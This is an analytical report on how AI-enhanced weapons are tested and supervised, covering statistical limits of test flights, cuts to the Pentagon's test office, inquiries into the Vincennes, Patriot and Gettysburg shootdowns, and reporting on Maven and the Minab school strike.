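The munition's true error rate may be far below the bound, but the brigade cannot learn that from this test. Testers would need about 3,000 flights without an error to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

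Smaller tests leave much more doubt. If the munition misidentifies three objects in 40 flights, the observed error rate is 7.5 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 18 percent. Another 100 flights without an error would lower that bound to between 5 and 6 percent. A manager who skips those flights to meet an October deadline may be fielding a munition that misidentifies one object in six.

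The calculation also depends heavily on the flights being independent. Recognition software tends to give the same result for nearly identical scenes. If the 300 flights covered only ten scenes, 30 times each, the testers might have only ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26 percent. Likewise, six soldiers who take turns with one faulty robot do not provide six independent tests of that type of robot.

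### When the bound no longer applies

The 1 percent bound applies only to the version of the munition that the testers flew and the mix of conditions they flew it in. An enemy will try to change that mix. Suppose the software always mistakes one unusual arrangement of pipes on a truck for a radar antenna, and one truck in 500 carries pipes that way. If the munition met one truck on each flight, the testers would have a 55 percent chance of never seeing the problem in 300 flights. An enemy who discovered it could put pipes on every truck in the valley, and the munition would then be wasted on trucks almost every time. Testers are likely to find such a weakness sooner by playing the enemy and trying to fool the software than by adding more ordinary flights.

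A change of terrain has a similar effect even if nobody plans it. If 270 of the 300 flights were over desert and 30 over a town, a brigade that fights in a town can safely rely only on the 30. If those 30 had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9.5 percent, or up to 950 wrong attacks in 10,000 uses. The testers could report a separate bound for each kind of terrain, which would be much more useful to the brigade than one figure for the whole test.

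If engineers retrain the software to find radars under snow, the 300 flights tested a version that the brigade no longer has. The Army can replay the sensor recordings from those flights through the new version overnight and look for decisions that have changed. The Department of Defense tells the services to retest software with automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. But recordings from summer flights contain no snow, and engineers who work with the same recordings for months may end up adjusting the software to suit them. So the Army would still need some new flights, mostly in winter conditions.

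Troops may use a munition far more often than testers did, so field records could eventually provide the thousands of trials needed to set a low upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks. However, the munition destroys itself and often the evidence too. Suppose units report no wrong attacks in 3,000 uses but notice only one wrong attack in ten. The upper bound is then 0.1 percent for wrong attacks that units notice but about 1 percent for all wrong attacks, the same as after 300 closely watched test flights with none. The incident repository that senators proposed would have the same limit.

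### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon now has fewer people to check whether tests are realistic and whether their results still apply. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly and effectively the Pentagon could get the best weapons to troops. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

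Counts of the staff cut differ. GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts by area that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The August letter to Hegseth cites the same audit but puts the starting number at 126. Posts for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9, while those for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5. The people in those five posts would presumably be responsible for an Army loitering munition if it were on the oversight list.

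That list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programs dropped, including the Army's new rifle. GAO found that several factors shortened the list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the decline. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs in the "middle tier," a faster route for prototyping and fielding. GAO reported concerns that the services might use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A drone program with a tight deadline would be an obvious candidate for this route.

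Members of the remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Hegseth's order also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff said that lack of access to the data hampered their oversight for about two months. Losing old test data is especially damaging for AI-enhanced weapons, because testers need it to compare a new version of the software with the last one.

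GAO concluded that the staff cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work or how well crews survive. Auditors would struggle to prove more than a risk, because shortfalls that nobody documented are hard to count.

In April 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the test budget by two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the figures below, in millions of dollars.

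| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

Live-fire testing would lose about 90 percent of its money. Operational testing, which probably matters more for finding recognition errors, would lose a third. The Pentagon's total budget for research, development and testing would grow from $210 billion to $344 billion, so a much smaller test office would have many more new weapons to test.

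Some of the office's work is arguably redundant. The services run the operational tests, while the office mainly approves plans, observes the tests and reports, so a smaller office would not necessarily mean fewer test flights. Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cut could speed up fielding but warned that it could remove critical independent oversight.

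The August letter came from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. They asked how the Pentagon's plans accounted for the services' cuts to their own testing capabilities, and complained that the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganization as of May 2026. Some Republicans also had doubts. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the decision "surprising" in 2025.

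Congress has resisted the cuts mainly through the budget. Within weeks, House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain them (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). Early in 2026, negotiators from both chambers agreed on $336 million for testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested (Capaccio, *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*). They also directed Hegseth to report on the cuts and explain how the Pentagon would meet its requirements for independent testing. Section 904 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The Pentagon then proposed the two-thirds cut in its next budget, and Warren and Norcross argue that it is not meeting that requirement.

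Test results have also become harder for outsiders to see. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the August letter. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money. Taking down finished reports saves very little money, and it removes a source soldiers could have used to look up a weapon's known faults, although commanders may still receive reports through official channels.

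The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would give the shrunken office more to do. The Arms Control Association notes that the office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the draft would make the head of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. That commander would also have to provide trained forces to use those systems, and so would be judging weapons that the command was waiting to receive. Unless the office's director put those weapons on the oversight list, the command might not need anyone outside it to approve the test plan.

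## What accident investigations found about crews and automated weapons

Tests seldom include a crew that believes it is under attack, has lost some radio links and must decide within a minute. Accident investigators reconstruct what such crews did, and three sets of inquiries are detailed enough to compare. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy jet and narrowly missed a second.

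All three cases involve air-defense systems, which combine radar, computers and missiles. Both cruisers carried the Navy's Aegis, and the third case involved the Army's Patriot. These systems mostly apply rules that engineers wrote, and none of the inquiries blames software that learned from data. The cases are still relevant to AI because Aegis and Patriot can already select and attack targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Much like the soldier with the loitering munition, their operators have a label on a screen, little time and no direct view of the object. Directive 3000.09 also exempts many weapons of this kind from senior review because a person supervises them, so it matters how well that supervision has worked.

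### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting an identification code on Mode III, the channel civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can use it too, so the code did not prove the plane was an airliner.

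An operator first labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor reported a reply on Mode II, a military channel, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of following the plane, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen that the senior officers used, where the crew's mistake appeared among the computer's data.

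Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire in defense of his ship. He told the admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf that he intended to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the admiral agreed on condition that the ship warned it first. The admiral had no live data link to check the identification, so he relied on the same wrong label.

One officer called out that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the plane was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire against his air-defense adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals that a fighter might give off. After the plane came within 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that it was descending toward them, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown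 the plane climbing. Rogers, whose own display was set to the gunboats, ordered the missiles fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft.

Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports partly to "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are convinced of an attack unconsciously fit new information to it. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer read out the shrinking distance to the plane and his listeners mistook it for altitude. The large screens could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to look down at a small readout.

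### Did the crew reject what the machine told them?

Researchers often cite Vincennes as a case of people distrusting a machine that was right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) adds that the crew rejected this identification.

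The inquiry does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. It supplied a code, a course and a rising altitude, and a person had to work out from these that the plane was an airliner. The petty officer came closest to rejecting correct data, since his own readout must have contradicted him. Rogers believed the adviser, who had believed the petty officer. The F-14 label came from trusting a stray reply on the ship's equipment, which is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion.

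Some evidence supports the usual reading. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away that was not in a gunfight, judged the same plane to be no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter signals and partly because of its course relative to his ship. His judgment apparently never reached Rogers.

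Crowe doubted that the crew's errors had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the plane would have remained an "assumed hostile" aircraft closing on a ship in battle, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal." If Crowe was right, the Navy would have needed to change how it treated unidentified aircraft near a civilian air route to save the airliner, because better screens and a calmer crew would not have been enough.

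Fogarty recommended that nobody be disciplined. Crist still sent the adviser a letter of censure, a mild and normally private rebuke, for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe objected, and the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it let an airliner fly into a battle.

### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was descending toward an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let them fire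 in self-defense. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors, most of which predated the minute the crew had to decide whether to fire. Patriot's computer used criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could meet the criteria. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

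The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed, which supports the common view that they trusted the machine too much. But a skeptical crew would have had almost nothing to check the label against, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The people who chose the criteria and wrote the training course had months to think about false alarms, far longer than the crew had.

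The British investigators could examine Patriot's criteria and judge them too broad. A trained neural network contains no such list for anyone to examine.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a Navy F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). Patriot had classified his jet as a ballistic missile, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reported. The board's full report is secret, and its public summary omits how long the crew had to decide and who authorized the shot. Neither that summary nor the British one mentions anyone being disciplined for either shootdown.

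Accounts conflict on how much the crews did. Breaking Defense, drawing on a paper by John Hawley, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was lost, so they fired unless a person overrode them. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues, in the 2024 study, write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. It is therefore unclear whether the Tornado crew approved a wrong label or failed to veto one. According to Hawley, the second shootdown happened after the Army had introduced safeguards meant to put people firmly in control, which makes it more troubling for anyone who sees a human decision as the remedy.

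### How a rare error becomes a common one

Figures from the Defense Science Board help explain why an operator could trust Patriot and still be wrong to fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, apparently with success every time. Two friendly aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,000 sorties. An error that rare would have had only about a 1.5 percent chance of appearing in 300 test flights.

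The error rate is much higher when measured by the crews' decisions to fire. They fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2/(9 + 2), or 18 percent, of their targets were friendly. Both figures are correct, but the first covers all friendly flights and the second covers only cases where a missile symbol is on the screen and the weapon is about to fire. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare errors can make up a large share of the alarms.

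The calculation leaves out every occasion when a crew saw a false missile symbol and held fire. If there were many, the symbols were even less reliable than the 18 percent figure indicates, and the operators prevented more mistaken launches than the record shows.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents including Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, puts more weight on software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors. The two explanations are compatible. More operator control over the Tornado engagement would have helped little while the criteria stayed so broad and the radio links so poor.

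### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea, hours after their first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of Gettysburg, the cruiser in charge of the group's air defense, had expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what followed, based on the Navy's investigation.

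The cruiser's crew mistook a Super Hornet approaching the carrier to land for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired a missile at it. Both aviators ejected before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them. A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the next missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently throughout the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out several times in the preceding days and hours. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land. The crew either did not hear calls for a ceasefire or did not act on them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the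 mistake.

This accident fits neither of the usual explanations about trust. The display shows no friendly signal both when the object is an enemy missile and when the receiver is broken. The crew's failure to notice the fault resembles automation bias, but other people had known about it and had not properly reported it up the chain of command.

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent," but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup," meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistake firmly enough.

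The Navy replaced the captain a little more than a month later, but it redacted names and punishments from the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replacement was a penalty. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" across all the operators involved and felt no obligation to publish them. The Navy also spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Another officer said the IFF problem had affected ships "across the board," so sailors on those other ships might have made the same mistake.

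The Navy judged this captain by a stricter standard than it had used for Rogers. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, much of which came from his crew. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision by "the totality of information available" to the captain. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because the airliner's true altitude was available on his own ship. The later standard gives captains more reason to check what they are told, but it also holds them responsible for data they may have no time to find.

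### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. The names below come from the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a group of settings that a crew can switch on.

| What the software does | What a person does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Identifies them and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
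| Also identifies them | Decides whether to fire | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Also picks out the threats | Fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Also fires | Can stop the attack | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and did little to develop judgment. The Navy assigned several officers and enlisted sailors to identify tracks, which they could do manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. On the day of the shootdown, Vincennes had one of its two Phalanx guns set to automatic, but with a "hold fire" command in place.

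Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its crews toward relying on the machine and the Navy toward relying on people. The contrast is real but less clear than it looks, because Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in 2003, while a cruiser has a larger crew and more kinds of target to sort out. Some of the evidence about the Navy also comes from a 1991 manual, written three years after the Vincennes shootdown.

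That manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty, a warning relevant to what happened on Gettysburg. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows that advice treats a silent aircraft much as Patriot's software did. The Gettysburg shootdown came a month after the study appeared, and the Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent it.

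In each well-documented case, the lack of a reply counted against the aircraft that was shot down. Flight 655 did not answer the cruiser's radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which plane they were for. The Tornado could not reply because its IFF had failed. In the Gettysburg case, the fault was on the ship sending the query. Designers of AI-enhanced weapons could make the display distinguish "no reply" from "receiver not working", and testers could switch the receiver off to see whether crews notice.

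Commanders also had good reason to fear failing to stop a real attack. After an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. According to a government audit that The Register reprinted, a software fault in 1991 kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans. Training crews to doubt every alarm would lead to more failures like these.

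### What the person in the loop added

Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles was the clearest example of useful human judgment. It gave the crew about a minute and a half more, but false reports that the plane was descending cancelled the benefit. The admiral who approved firing required a warning to the plane but provided no new information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have delayed firing, but their training discouraged it. On Gettysburg, people made both decisions to fire.

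In each of these cases, someone outside the firing crew was better placed to see the mistake. The captain of Sides had judged the airliner harmless. The Patriot battalion headquarters had voice and data links that the battery lacked. Others in the Truman group were calling for a ceasefire. A working connection to someone with different information is therefore a much better safeguard than a second approver who sees the same label as the first. For the loitering munition, that could mean showing the operator raw, unlabeled video from another drone before the software's label appears.

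None of this proves that the machines would have done better alone. Fogarty's remark about the computer data suggests that Aegis might not have fired on the airliner, but that would have depended on the crew's settings for unidentified aircraft. People also make this kind of mistake when they aren't using an automated air-defense system. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. In March 2026 sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had probably shot down three American jets during the war with Iran (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

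### What the inquiries leave out

Investigators study the engagements that went wrong. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Iranian military planes accounted for 125 of those challenges and airliners for only two, so a crew with that experience had some reason to expect a military plane. Those challenges are also the closest thing to a record of averted accidents, but nobody held an inquiry into how the crews got them right. In the inquiries that were held, crews using two kinds of air-defense system fired on five friendly or civilian aircraft. That is too few cases to show whether crews usually trust their machines too much or too little.

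Hindsight makes the clues look clearer than they were. Fogarty's team could line up the altitude readings second by second, knowing that the plane was an airliner, while the crew heard them on an overloaded voice circuit during a gunfight. Memory is unreliable too. One sailor kept remembering an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed that the airliner passed through that height about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell. The tapes did not record what Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer had called up on their displays, so nobody can be sure what those three were looking at.

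The Vincennes investigators also worked for the people whose decisions they examined. Crist commanded American forces in the region, chose Fogarty from his own staff and then reviewed his report. Crowe, who reviewed it next, had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. To his credit, Fogarty corrected both errors. But he attributed the fight with the gunboats to Iran and quoted radio warnings that placed the cruiser in international waters. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history, places the cruiser in Iranian waters.

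The service that had lost the Tornado ran the British inquiry, so the board had less reason than the US Army to protect Patriot. The Army shared evidence and witness statements, which gave the board enough access to find out what was wrong with the system. The board faulted Patriot's criteria, rules, training and procedures, as well as the Tornado's own IFF and the instructions to its crew.

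## What reporting from recent wars shows

The Aegis and Patriot crews each had to judge one object on a screen, but headquarters staff in recent wars have had to judge hundreds of possible targets a day. Armies have used AI largely to help them find and rank those targets. No government has published an inquiry into this work as thorough as the one on USS Vincennes, and the public has learned about it mostly from reporters, officials, suppliers and campaigners. In each case it matters who decided what confidence level the software had to reach, how long people had to check its suggestions, and whether they could reject one.

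### What Maven takes in and what it proposes

Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, shows intelligence from many places on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Recognition software searches drone video and satellite images and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A user who selects a box can compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft and weapons that could hit the target. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems.

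Several people share the approval of a target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders for the units. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, so any of these people could in principle object to one. The Pentagon has not published how often anyone does.

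It is also unclear who decides how confident the software must be before it draws a box. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures, produced the recognition models until at least March 2026, when a memo ordered that oversight of Maven move to Stanley's office. That office, which also writes the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI, now manages a system that the guidance covers.

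Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since then, but CSIS relied partly on Palantir's own documents and Pentagon demonstrations. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed against Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

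Analysts did not trust Maven at first. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, described its early trial in Somalia in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The labels flickered on and off between video frames and marked far too many things, and analysts soon stopped using the software. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' job to work beside them. Together they settled details such as whether a label should be an outlined box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. Even Maven's own doubters began to change their minds when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

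One striking success can win people over, but it doesn't show how often the software is wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and that harm rose. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effects from those of other changes in the campaign. But the increase is a reason to doubt that the case of the man in the bushes proved that the software worked.

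### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of what Maven can do comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that a cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell was reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

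Much of the work that disappeared was probably drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was not describing the 2003 cell, but if his figures roughly applied to it, its 2,000 members did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people cannot do that much analysis even if Maven gathers all the data, so either the software also does some of the analysis or each target gets less analysis.

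Output and headcount also don't measure how many targets each cell got wrong. The corps tried to find out how its analysts used the software, which comes closer to measuring how much they relied on it than any count of targets does. According to AFCEA, a general from the corps told a 2024 conference that every 90 days people stood over the analysts as Maven labeled an object a tank, to check the decision that followed.

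### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Task & Purpose, Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 after a month, which is about 430 a day.

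AI's contribution to that pace is harder to establish. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Manson points out that striking 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". A military with enough aircraft, missiles and planning time can also do it with older methods.

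Accounts conflict about what the language model Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the operator use Maven's other parts, several of which are older than any language model. The account given by the Times and Defense One is more specific and fits what is known of Maven's design. It also means that removing Claude, as the Pentagon set out to do in its dispute with Anthropic, would leave most of the targeting software in place.

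### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The UN mission concluded that they were, and two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the military's preliminary inquiry had too. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). President Trump at first disputed that the missiles were American, and in July the Associated Press (2026) found that the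 administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site.

Reports also agree that the underlying mistake was an outdated record. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as military, although a fence separated it from the base by 2016. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database. Officers who work from old records are supposed to check them against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

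So people made the original error years before the war. No public evidence suggests that recognition software mislabeled a picture of a school as a base. It is still disputed whether AI carried the error forward and made people less likely to catch it.

According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources involved in the internal review said that Maven used the wrong record and recommended the school for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on the list of proposed targets, which had taken hours in earlier wars, now took minutes. The command's specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site.

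Three people gave CNN an account with a different emphasis, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true. Staff in a hurry might accept a machine's recommendation to save time and dismiss its warning for the same reason. If that happened, "too much trust in AI" is only part of the explanation.

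All these sources are anonymous, and the best-informed also have reasons to slant their accounts. An officer who approved the target may want to blame the software, and someone who runs Maven may want to blame the officer. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, which is compatible with everything Bloomberg reported. David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, has said he believes a human made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment.

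The Pentagon's inquiry might settle much of this. CNN reported, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the midterm elections on November 3. The results were still secret on November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared.

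For Minab, the important threshold was how old intelligence could be before someone had to recheck it. Software apparently issued a warning, but no known rule required anyone to stop. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target. Commanders had the authority to refuse it, but a commander who sees a valid-looking entry and has no reason to doubt it is unlikely to use that authority.

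### The critics' case

On September 16, five witnesses discussed military AI before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research centers and a Ukrainian-led institute, but nobody from the Pentagon. Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

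One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, gave O'Connor a fuller version in November. He said reviewers have so little time with each target that mistakes are inevitable, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage because the same software combines intelligence for so many recommendations. A fault in Maven could affect targets at every headquarters that uses it, not only those reviewed by one careless analyst.

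CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports the usual reply that outdated intelligence, not AI itself, was probably responsible for Minab. This is right about where the error began, but it is less convincing as a defense of the targeting process, because reviewers were supposed to find such errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterward matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

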